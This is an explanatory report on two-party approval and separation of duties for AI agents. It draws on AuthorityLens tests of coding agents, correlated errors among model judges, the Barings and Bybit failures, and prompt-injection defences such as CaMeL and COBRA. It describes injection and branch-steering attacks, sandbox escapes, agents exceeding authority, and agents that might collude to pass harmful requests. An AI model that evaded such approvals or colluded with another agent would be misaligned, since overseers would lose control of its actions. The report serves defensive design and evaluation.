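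2. The request goes to an accounts clerk who can approve changes but can't create requests. The agent can create requests but can't approve them. This prevents either of them from making a change alone, and a thief with the clerk's password would still need somebody else's request.
3. The approval includes a hash of the request, which is a short code computed from its exact contents. Altering one digit of the account number would produce a different code. This prevents anyone from getting approval for one account and then substituting another.
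4. The approval works only once. Suppose the company learns in April that a criminal controls the new account, and restores the old details. This rule prevents anyone from reusing the March approval to switch the account again.
5. The approval expires after 24 hours. This prevents unused approvals from piling up and taking effect months later, when the facts may have changed.
6. A separate records service makes the change, and neither the agent nor the clerk can write to the records directly. Just before it does so, the service checks the hash, the expiry time, whether anyone has used the approval before, whether the clerk still has permission to approve and whether the old account is still the current one. If any check fails, it changes nothing. This prevents the agent from skipping the approval, and it catches anything that changed after the clerk agreed.

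With all six steps in place, the company can claim that the agent can't change a supplier's bank details alone. This procedural claim is true even if the clerk is careless. But the company probably cares more about the claim that no forged change goes through, which depends on the clerk's miss rate. If the agent passes on ten forged requests a year and the clerk misses 10% of them, one a year will get through on average, even when every step works as designed.

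The clerk will do better with information that the forger doesn't control. Rereading the email adds little, while phoning Keller Print on a number the company already had is much better, provided the agent can't edit that number.

Such a procedure is manageable because suppliers rarely change banks, but it would overload the clerk if the company applied it to all 200 monthly payments.

### Approvals tied to what a human read

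*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon, ties approvals to exact content in a system for running AI agents. Its basic rule is that nobody who can write something with an effect may also authorise it. A Makefile, for example, lists the commands a computer should run to build a program, so an agent that could both edit and run one could choose its own commands.

In L3M an agent may edit the Makefile, but only a human can "bless" it. The blessing is a hash of the Makefile, the files it literally includes and the scripts it calls. L3M stores this hash where no agent session can write, and runs the Makefile only while the contents of these files match the hash. After any edit to them, a human must bless the Makefile again. The agent also can't supply extra arguments when the Makefile runs, because they might change what the approved commands do.

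Unlike the approval for Keller Print's bank details, a blessing never expires and can be used any number of times. That suits a build that may run the same commands dozens of times a day, but it would be dangerous for a payment, because one approval would authorize repeated transfers. The hash also proves only that the file hasn't changed, so a human who blesses a Makefile without reading it has approved whatever it contains.

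L3M can also divide the work between agents. A builder agent can write and compile a program but not run it, while a runner agent can run the program but not alter it. If a prompt injection takes over the builder, the resulting code does not run until a parent agent hands it to the runner. Eisenach and colleagues point out that compiling can execute code, so the builder still needs a sandbox.

### Separating private data from the network

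Dividing duties can put a number on how much information an agent could leak. Eisenach and colleagues consider a project whose source code is private but whose agents need to search the web. One agent can read the code but has no network access. Another can use the network but can't see the code, and the two communicate only by messages. If the private agent sends a message of fixed length *k* bytes, then

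information leaked about the code ≤ 8*k* bits

however many web pages the other agent visits. It can't reveal more about the code than it received, and a byte holds eight bits.

A 100-byte question can therefore leak at most 800 bits. The limit protects well against someone copying a hundred megabytes of source code, which is a million times as much data, but poorly against the theft of an encryption key, which is often only 256 bits long. The total leak also grows with the number of questions, and L3M doesn't yet limit that total. Varying the timing or length of messages could also carry information, so the bound holds only if the system prevents such variation or counts it.

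The same approach can limit prompt injection. A helper agent with no permissions reads an untrusted web page, and a program reduces the helper's answer to "yes", "no" or "unclear" before passing it to the main agent. A malicious page might cause a wrong answer, but it can't send the main agent an instruction. In a payment system, a helper could read each email and report only whether it mentions new bank details.

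These divisions exist only if someone sets them up. L3M lets a human give a single agent access to both the private code and the network. Eisenach and colleagues have machine-checked proofs about many of L3M's individual checks, but don't claim to have proved that a whole session is safe.

### Access to model weights

Anthropic lists two-party authorization for access to model weights as one of more than 100 security controls in the ASL-3 protections it introduced in May 2025. With this rule, a criminal who takes over one employee's account still needs a second person's approval. The rule should also help against a dishonest employee, although ASL-3 did not promise protection from every insider.

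Two-party approval for people doesn't control what programs can do. The servers that answer customers' questions have to load the weights, and presumably nobody approves each load. An employee or a code-writing AI agent who could change the software on those servers might never need to request access. Two-party approval therefore has to be combined with controls on software changes. Alongside it, Anthropic lists change management and restrictions on which software staff computers can run.

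### Testing whether the separation is real

A company can have two job titles, two agents and an approval button, and still let one party do everything. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, test for this by starting from outcomes, such as someone deleting a file outside an agent's workspace. For each outcome they look for every minimal sufficient coalition, which is a group of parties that

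- can bring about the outcome together under the system's rules, and
- can no longer do so if any one member drops out.

They illustrate the idea with a bank employee who handles a client's claim for compensation. If the employee has no access to payments, no group can pay the client. If the employee has direct access, the minimal group is the employee alone. If a reviewer has to approve the payment, the minimal group is the employee and the reviewer. The size of the smallest group shows how many parties the system requires.

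For the payments company, the outcome might be that Keller Print's money goes to a different account. The six-step approval requires both the agent and the clerk. But if a database administrator can edit supplier records directly, the administrator alone is also a minimal group, so the smallest group has one member. If the agent can use the administrator's password, the agent alone is a minimal group too, and the approval procedure provides no separation.

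Chen and colleagues applied the test to three AI coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenCode. They checked 13 configurations against the same list of 599 outcomes, including ones for files, networks, user accounts and databases. The table shows nine of the configurations.

| Product and setting | Outcomes it can bring about | Average size of smallest group |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, Ask for approval | 597 | 1.47 |
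| Codex, Approve for me | 597 | 1.47 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 1.00 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 1.86 |
| Gemini CLI, Default with Model Review | 552 | 2.84 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 552 | 1.01 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo with Model Review | 552 | 1.99 |

In Codex's two approval modes, 279 of the 597 possible outcomes (46.7%) require two parties. The second party is the user in "Ask for approval" and a reviewing AI model in "Approve for me". In Full Access, no outcome requires a second party. This setting adds only two possible outcomes, so its main effect is to let Codex reach those 279 without anyone's agreement.

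OpenCode's settings are misleading in a different way. Its Plan mode is meant mainly for planning and restricts the usual way of editing files, but it leaves other permitted routes to the same results. A single party can therefore bring about the same 537 outcomes in Plan mode as in Build mode. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes most of the routes, which reduces the number of possible outcomes from 552 to 76. A company that chose a tool because it had a "plan mode" could get either result.

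### More agents can mean more copies

Adding an agent doesn't necessarily add a check. Suppose the payments company buys a second agent, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly changing Keller Print's bank details. If either agent can make the change alone, the chance that at least one does so is about 2%. If both must agree to the same change and their mistakes are independent, it is 0.01%. (Two copies of one model may well make the same mistake, which would bring the figure back towards 1%.)

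Chen and colleagues call these arrangements replication and separation of authority, and they use a score to tell them apart. A party gets 1 point for each outcome it can bring about alone, ½ if it needs one other party and ⅓ if it needs two. It gets nothing for an outcome it can't help to bring about. The score is the average over all 599 outcomes. In "Ask for approval" mode, the Codex assistant can bring about 318 outcomes alone and 279 with the user, so its score is

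(318 + 279 × ½) / 599 ≈ 0.76

Codex can also start further assistants, which inherit the first assistant's permissions. This is replication, because each new assistant also scores 0.76 and the original's score doesn't fall. OpenCode's helper agents, including one whose stated role is only to explore code, also match its main agent's score of 0.90.

Separation of duties lowers the original party's score. In Gemini CLI's Yolo mode, which rarely asks the user for anything, the assistant scores 0.92. With Model Review on, a second model must approve nearly everything, and the assistant's score falls to 0.47.

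The test measures what is possible, not how likely or harmful each outcome is. It counts all 599 outcomes equally, so the 46.7% that require two parties in Codex might not include the most dangerous ones. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that they may have missed some routes, in which case an outcome could need fewer parties than they report. They count every required reviewer as a full party, even if it is careless or closely resembles the agent it reviews, and they note that human approvers accept most of the permission requests they see.

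## When do two approvers fail together?

Two clerks who each have to recognise forged changes to bank details are both detectors. Dual authorization guarantees only that two parties took part. The harm it prevents depends on how often both miss the same forgery.

### The arithmetic of joint approval

Suppose each clerk passes 5% of harmful requests. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both pass the same one is

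0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

which is twenty times better than one clerk. But mistakes often share a cause. Both clerks may have had the same training, or the forger may have copied the supplier's letterhead perfectly. Reliability engineers allow for this with the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of each party's failures comes from a cause that makes every party fail at once. If β is one fifth, the chance that both clerks pass a harmful request is

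0.2 × 0.05 + (0.8 × 0.05)² ≈ 1.2%

The first term is the common-cause failure, and it makes up most of the total. A third clerk shrinks only the second term.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | One approver | Two approvers | Three approvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 5% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 2.6% | 2.5% |

With β at 0.2, even a hundred clerks would let through 1% of harmful requests. Making the company's two clerks less alike, so that β fell to 0.1, would stop more harmful requests than hiring a third.

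Researchers more often measure the correlation ρ between two parties' errors. If both have miss rate p, then

chance that both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

At a miss rate of 5%, a correlation of ρ = 0.2 also gives a 1.2% chance that both approvers miss, so ρ has much the same effect as β when there are two approvers.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In the 1980s some engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having several people write versions of the same program separately and taking a vote among their outputs. The calculations behind this method, called N-version programming, assumed that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

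Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and every program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that they had good reason to trust.

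The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

Some pairs failed together much more often than others. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them too. If the two had failed independently, they would probably never have failed together. A system that failed only when both programs made the same mistake would have been no safer than the Virginia program alone.

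Many of the shared mistakes came from the difficulty of the problem. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Separating the programmers didn't prevent such mistakes, just as separating two clerks doesn't make a good forgery easier to spot.

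The results also give a reason to use a second approver. The average program failed about 700 times in the million tests, while a pair picked at random failed together only about 13 times. That is a big improvement, even though the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one if the programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson, who studied one small problem, similarly concluded only that several versions together may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that the method never works.

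The payments company could test its own clerks in the same way. In 1,000 trials with forged requests, independent clerks would both miss two or three, and clerks with a β of 0.2 would both miss about twelve. This test doesn't work for systems that must almost never fail, because joint failures would be too rare to count. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can't justify assuming independence for such systems.

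### Different models, similar mistakes

Language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with the idea again. Models have also made it cheap to add approvers. The payments company could have models from three developers check every request, hoping that the models would make different mistakes.

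Different models make different mistakes less often than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

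Newer models also tend to be wrong on the same questions. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to pick the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. Two judges with an 8% error rate would both be wrong on about 0.6% of questions if their errors were independent, but on nearly 5% with a correlation of 0.56.

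Choosing models from different developers made little difference to the correlation, which averaged 0.42 between leading models from different developers and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. Pairing a strong model with a weak one lowered it much more. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07, though the small models were right about 66% of the time. If these error rates were miss rates, a pair with one strong and one weak approver would pass about 3.6% of harmful requests, compared with 4.8% for a pair from the three strongest models.

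So a worse model can be a better second approver, but the weak model would also refuse about a third of the good requests. That might be acceptable for changes to bank details, where a refusal could prompt a phone call to the supplier, but not for every invoice.

Adding more models brings quickly diminishing returns. A panel of n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ is worth roughly

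n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation was 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges, and no number of similar models could be worth more than 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people disagree about and took the majority view of 100 people as correct, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings.

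Much of this research studies majority votes, whereas under joint approval a single refusal blocks a request. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, worse than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. If the questions had been harmful requests, a majority vote would have let through 15.7% of them, while requiring all 15 to approve would have let through 1.6%. The stricter rule would also have blocked every good request that any of the 15 misjudged.

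A different kind of AI may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared language models with decision models, another type of automatic judge, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Giving the approvers different information is more promising. *JuryProbe* (2026) looks for cases in which a panel of models is likely to accept a false claim unanimously, and sends those cases to be checked against evidence. At the payments company, one approver could read the supplier's email while the other checked the new account with the supplier's bank, without seeing the email, so that a forger would have to deceive two sources instead of one.

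### Barings: two roles and one person

Barings, Britain's oldest merchant bank, collapsed in February 1995. Nick Leeson had become a trader in its Singapore office in 1992. According to Human Factors 101's *Barings Bank*, he opened account 88888, which was meant for inexperienced traders' errors and should have been closed out every day. He used it over the next two years to hide trading losses.

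In a bank, the traders in the front office make deals, and the back office processes the paperwork and settles them, so a second party can notice when a trader's story doesn't match the records. But in June 1993 Barings promoted Leeson to general manager of the Singapore business, which put him in charge of both offices.

Leeson was supposed to be doing arbitrage (profiting from small price differences between markets), which Barings regarded as risk-free. The reported profits were extraordinarily high. The Chancellor of the Exchequer told Parliament in July 1995 that management had not questioned them (Hansard, 1995). Some information about the hidden account was available in London, but nobody analysed it, and nobody at Barings accepted responsibility for Leeson's activities for the whole of 1994.

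An internal audit may have given a more direct warning in July 1994. Pirani's *Case Study*, published by a risk-management vendor, reports that the audit pointed out Leeson's double role and that managers ignored it. Administrators took over the Barings group on 26 February 1995, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). *‘The Old Lady and the Alchemist’ or ‘The Collapse of Barings’* puts the loss at £827 million.

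The two offices still existed, but one person controlled both, so β was effectively 1. A more careful back office would have helped only if its staff could overrule their own manager. The remedy is to separate the people as well as the job titles, and software can enforce part of this by denying settlement permissions to anyone who can trade. Someone also has to check the separation again after every promotion, because Barings lost it through an ordinary change of job. AuthorityLens, the test described in the previous section, would have found that Leeson could get past both offices by himself.

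### Bybit: three signers and one display

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit kept a large store of the currency ether in a "cold" wallet, one whose keys stay offline, and at least three separate people had to approve any transfer out of it. On 21 February 2025 the signers approved what looked like a routine transfer, and thieves took more than $1.4 billion. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, call it the largest cryptocurrency theft ever recorded.

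The signers all relied on Safe{Wallet}, an outside company's software for approving transfers. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* explains that the thieves had compromised that company's systems and manipulated the display, so the signers saw one transaction and authorised another. The FBI attributed the theft to the North Korean government's Lazarus Group.

Each signature was genuine, and requiring ten signers instead of three would have made no difference if all ten had trusted the same display. The small devices that held the signers' keys could also show transaction details, but according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, the signers approved the transfer without checking the full details there. TechTarget reports that Safe{Wallet} later added a message urging users to always verify transactions on those devices.

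The payments company's approval procedure could fail in the same way. Its hash ensures that nobody changes a request after the clerk approves it, but this doesn't help if the clerk's screen shows a different account number from the one in the request. A second clerk using the same software would see the same wrong number. The second approval should therefore go through a separate system that reads the request directly and shows the account number in a form that is easy to compare.

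### Why more guards can mean less security

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American nuclear sites rushed to add guards. Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could make the sites less secure. Ghaffarzadegan describes Sagan's three reasons in *How a System Backfires*.

Any new guard might be working for the attackers. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, cites a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. Dual authorization reduces this risk because one corrupt approver can't pass a request alone. How much it helps depends largely on whether the company names two approvers or lets any two people from a larger group approve. A group of 20 contains 190 possible pairs, compared with three in a group of three, and a dishonest employee could choose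 the most careless colleague as a partner.

**Shirking.** People check less carefully when they expect someone else to check too. Don Norman gives a possible example in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed, apparently because of switches installed upside down, although more than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. Norman suspects the number of reviewers was part of the reason.

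The damage depends on how fast each person's effort falls as more people are added. In Sagan's example, one guard stops 75% of attacks, and each additional guard lowers every guard's rate by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004) replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that a proportional fall is more plausible, with each new guard multiplying every guard's rate by 0.85. If the guards' failures are otherwise independent, the two assumptions give very different results.

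| Guards | Attacks stopped, Sagan's assumption | Attacks stopped, Bunn's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

Bunn pointed out that no public data showed which curve is more accurate, and that a larger guard force also makes two-person rules possible. Both assumptions favour a second guard, and probably a second clerk too. If one clerk working alone has a 5% miss rate, two otherwise independent clerks miss more between them only if shirking pushes each one's miss rate above 22%.

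**Overcompensation.** People take more risks when they feel protected. Suppose the company lets one clerk approve payments of up to €10,000 and two clerks approve up to €100,000. One clerk misses 5% of forged requests, so a forged request for the maximum costs €500 on average. With two independent clerks it would cost €250, so the higher limit looks safe. But if β is 0.2, it costs about €1,160, more than twice as much as with one clerk.

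In Ghaffarzadegan's simulations, common-mode errors made security worse as guards were added, and shirking added to the damage. Overcompensation did no harm by itself, but it left the system more vulnerable to common-mode errors. The simulations use assumed numbers, so they show that these effects are possible but don't establish how strong they are.

### The habit of approving

People who use AI agents get too many approval requests, which is a simpler problem than shirking. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave the figure as 93%.

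A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, since most requests are harmless. Testing how well people review requires showing them requests they should refuse.

Anthropic ran sessions with 1,053 paid testers who believed they were taking part in a coding study. In each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused only 13.6% of these commands overall, with a rate of about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's auto mode, in which an AI classifier reviews the agent's actions, blocked 89% of the same commands.

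The published totals also show what would have happened if both the tester and the classifier had needed to approve.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The classifier alone missed 116 commands (11.0%). Adding a human tester would have reduced that to 110 (10.4%). The classifier's and testers' mistakes were nearly independent, with a correlation of about 0.09, but the testers added almost nothing because they caught so few commands. They caught only 5% of the commands the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, which suggests that some commands are hard for both.

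Anthropic published these figures to support a change to its own product. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. But people could do much better than an 86% miss rate and remain poor approvers. Anthropic recommends that users still review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Asking less often should help but isn't enough, since the testers missed about 83% even early in their sessions. The requests also have to be worth reading. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. This shows that users read plans and are willing to refuse them. It doesn't prove that they would catch a dangerous plan, since many of these users may just want a different design.

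Too many prompts can also drive people to remove the check. Norman adds a fourth problem to Sagan's three: dedicated workers get around security rules that hinder their work. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. A better arrangement lets software handle routine actions within fixed limits and saves human approval for actions that are rare, serious and hard to undo.

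The payments company already asks its clerk only about new bank details. It could also copy Anthropic's experiment by occasionally planting a forged request, which the records service would discard if the clerk approved it. This would measure the clerk's miss rate and make forgeries common enough for the clerk to keep looking for them.

### Agents that approve each other's requests

If the approver is also an AI agent, the requesting agent might in effect approve its own request, even without any bad intent. Claude Code can hand part of a task to a subagent, which receives the main agent's instruction where a user's instruction would normally go, so anything the main agent asks for looks authorised by the user. Anthropic therefore has its classifier check the task when the main agent hands it over, while it is still clear who chose it, and check the subagent's actions before the results come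 back.

For dual authorization, the system can enforce a stricter rule that an agent's approval doesn't count if the requester started that agent, gave it instructions or can use its password. The system has to record how each agent started so that a chain of ten subagents still counts as one party.

An agent can also persuade an honest approver. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material it has read, so the agent can't argue for its request and a prompt injection on a web page can't reach the classifier directly. Anthropic found that including the agent's messages and the material it had read made the classifier worse at catching agents that exceeded their authority. However, without them the classifier can't always determine where the agent got a detail such as a job number. In an early test it missed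 17% of 52 real cases, usually because it identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

Deliberate collusion is harder to rule out. Suppose there is a 1% chance that two agents share an aim that would lead both to pass a harmful request, and that otherwise they are independent with a miss rate of 5%. The chance that a harmful request gets through is then

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0025 ≈ 1.25%

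Nearly all of the risk that both approvers fail together comes from possible collusion. Two copies of one model are the most likely to share an aim, so using different model families should help. It is unclear how much, because the studies of correlated errors measured honest mistakes rather than willingness to collude.

*Godzilla Strategies* objects to using one AI to oversee another, comparing it to asking Godzilla to protect Tokyo from Mega-Godzilla. It argues that people use an AI overseer because they can't spot the problems themselves, so if the overseer fails, nobody notices in time to recover. A commenter replied that the overseer could be limited to a single yes-or-no signal, which a simple machine would carry out. A failed overseer would then leave people no worse off than having none, unless trusting it had made them more reckless. The essay's author answered that such safeguards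 tend to fail together, and that the main objection was to plans that rely on one AI overseeing another as their primary protection.

The payments company can follow both pieces of advice. It can let a second agent refuse payments but not create or change them, or raise any limit. It can also keep the payment service's cap of €20,000 a day, whether or not the second agent approves. Then, even if the two agents collude, they can take no more than the first could have taken alone.

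## What has been measured when AI agents work behind procedural limits?

Since 2025, researchers have tested procedural limits on working agents. The limits usually stopped most or all attacks, but they also stopped some of the agents' legitimate work. Most tests used prompt injection, a convenient way to make an agent act against its user.

### Designing for a model that can be fooled

Early defences against prompt injection were mostly detectors, such as filters that look for planted instructions. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites a study in which attackers got past twelve recent defences by adapting to them.

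The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) that prompt injection may never go away. In SQL injection, a database runs text from a web form as a command. Programmers can prevent this by marking which parts are commands and which are data. A language model receives everything as one stream of text, so this fix isn't available. The NCSC therefore advises developers to assume that an attack will succeed, and to limit the damage with safeguards that don't depend on the model. If the remaining risk is still too high, a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

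Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns similar advice into a checklist. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

- It reads material from people the user has no reason to trust.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as a human approving its actions. The payments agent has all three, since it reads strangers' invoices, sees the company's accounts and proposes payments. The rule is easy to apply, but it doesn't limit how much harm an agent can do. An agent that reads invoices and moves money could still pay a fraudster, even without access to private data.

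### How CaMeL works

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a much more detailed design, CaMeL, in 2025. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains it with an assistant that sends emails. Suppose instead that the finance manager types "Pay the latest invoice from Keller Print" to the payments agent.

1. A privileged model reads this request and writes a short program: fetch the invoice, find the amount and account number, and propose the payment. It never sees the invoice.
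2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that carries out the program line by line, fetches the invoice.
3. A quarantined model reads the invoice and returns the amount and account number. It has no tools, so a planted instruction can make it return a wrong answer but can't make it do anything else.
4. The interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may see it. It also tracks any new values that the program calculates from these.
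5. Before the program uses the payment tool, the interpreter checks the tags against the company's policy. If the policy accepts account numbers only from the supplier records, the interpreter blocks the payment or asks the manager.

The first three steps follow an older idea of Willison's, which *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) calls the dual LLM pattern. In that pattern, the privileged model can pass the account number along by name without reading it. A forged invoice can't add a step to the plan, but it can still supply the wrong account number. CaMeL's last two steps address that problem, but they don't check whether the amount is reasonable unless someone writes a policy for it, so the company would still want its cap.

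Willison likes that CaMeL doesn't add another AI model to detect attacks. A filter that catches 99% of attacks is of little use against an attacker who can keep looking for the other 1%. CaMeL instead requires trust in the interpreter and in whoever writes the policies. Its creators acknowledge that these policies are a burden to write and maintain, and that users may develop approval fatigue.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

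Researchers often test such designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 harmless tasks involving office work, banking, messaging and travel. In the attack tests, some of the material the agent reads contains planted instructions. *AgentSys* (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. CaMeL cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 30.7% to zero, but it also cut the share of harmless tasks completed from 63.5% to 30.0%. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, which completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. Both papers promote rival systems, so the researchers had little reason to tune CaMeL carefully.

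Many of these failures happen because the model can't write or finish the program. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined 5,581 cases in which CaMeL with the model MiniMax-M2.7 blocked an attack but left the user's task unfinished. In 84% of them, the agent made at most two tool calls and then stopped with a message, usually after fetching some information but before using it. A study that reported only whether attacks were blocked would count all 5,581 cases as successes.

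CaMeL reduces task completion less for stronger models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 112 professional tasks that several agents had to complete together. With CaMeL, the share of tasks completed fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Some tasks don't fit the design no matter how good the model is. If the manager says "Do what our accountant asks in this email", nobody can write the plan without reading the email, and letting the email determine the plan would remove the protection.

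Operating a computer through its screen is nearly as awkward, because the next click usually depends on what the screen shows. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, handled this by having the planner write a branch for every situation it could anticipate, such as a cookie notice covering the page. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five and four on AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan went unused. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating the screen, the system completed 57% of 109 tasks when it had five attempts at each, but only 28% on the first attempt. The first-attempt figure would matter more to a payments company, because an agent should not attempt the same payment repeatedly.

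AgentDojo's tasks are fairly predictable, which may also make defences seem to reduce task completion less than they do. *AgentDyn* (2026) found that unprotected GPT-4o completed about half the tasks under attack, both on AgentDojo and on a new set of more open-ended tasks. With defences added, it usually still completed more than half the tasks on AgentDojo but did much worse on the new set.

### Limits on data as well as plans

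CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that it doesn't automatically extend to agents that give each other work, because one agent's untrusted data can become part of the next agent's instructions. In their tests, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% succeeded when each agent used it separately. None succeeded once the software also kept instructions and data apart in the messages between agents. This last step reduced the task completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

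The difference between 0.2% and zero matters because every remaining attack crossed a boundary between agents, where the theory predicted a gap. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this benchmark even without CaMeL, so the benchmark can't measure how much CaMeL helps that model. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks succeed against such models.

Another weakness of a fixed plan with branches is that misleading material can influence which branch the agent follows. Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, built 199 attack cases around this kind of problem. Where they could run the comparison, attacks succeeded 89.5% of the time against a plain two-model design. Their own system, COBRA, stopped all 199 attacks. It decides in advance which websites, operations and values each branch may use, and checks every outgoing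 web request and tool call against that decision.

How much useful work is lost under COBRA depends on what it is compared with. It kept 97% of the useful work of the plain two-model design, which had already lost some. On a separate set of 361 tasks, Sonnet 5 completed 38.8% under COBRA and 51.0% when it worked freely.

A limit can also be too coarse to stop an attack. In one benchmark, restricting the agent to the right website stopped the five attacks that needed another site, but none of the 14 that used a forbidden operation on the permitted site. COBRA stopped all 19 when it had a list of the site's operations and knew which ones the task required. Few websites publish such a list, and some site owners may not want to make their sites easier for agents to use. Zingrillo and colleagues also found that in 13 of 1,223 tests with tampered tools, the harmful request was identical to the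 legitimate one, so no check on the request, however detailed, could tell them apart.

### An experiment with separated duties

The studies above mostly restrict what an injected instruction can do. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, starts from the more pessimistic assumption that the agent itself is the attacker. The system divides the work between four parties:

- A planner proposes an action.
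- A policy gate allows the action, refuses it or asks a human.
- An executor carries out approved actions after checking the approval again.
- An auditor reviews the log.

The gate is ordinary software with 17 rules. The agent can't write to the gate, its rules or the log.

Jing built 313 test cases and ran them against eight versions of the system, five of which are in the table. Of the test cases, 54 were normal work. The others included plainly dangerous operations, attempts to get a forbidden action past the rules, misuse of approvals, and faults such as a missing policy file. The table's middle column covers 117 working attempts to get past the rules.

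| Version | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 98.3% | 0% |
| Simple rules about commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles, with a check that approved files haven't changed | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, inside an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The last two versions differ only in the sandbox, so by the table's figures, the sandbox stopped three-quarters of the attacks that remained. It also caused all the refusals of harmless tasks, since the gate refused none. The gate allowed work in some folders that the sandbox did not, so an operator could avoid many of these refusals by making the two lists of allowed folders match.

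The 7.7% comes partly from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox, 66 gave a usable result, and five of those (7.6%) had some effect. The close match with 7.7% is partly luck, because the simulation also predicted effects from five of the 94, but not the same five. Only one of the five real cases was a clear escape from the sandbox. Switching the sandbox off gave better evidence that it works. Of the 88 attacks Jing could compare, 45 were stopped with the sandbox on but got through with it off.

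Jing also reports a "false allow" rate of 23.0% for the complete version. The rate appears to cover the 74 plainly dangerous operations, and it includes those that the gate referred to a human. The share of all harmful actions that get through could therefore be well above 7.7%.

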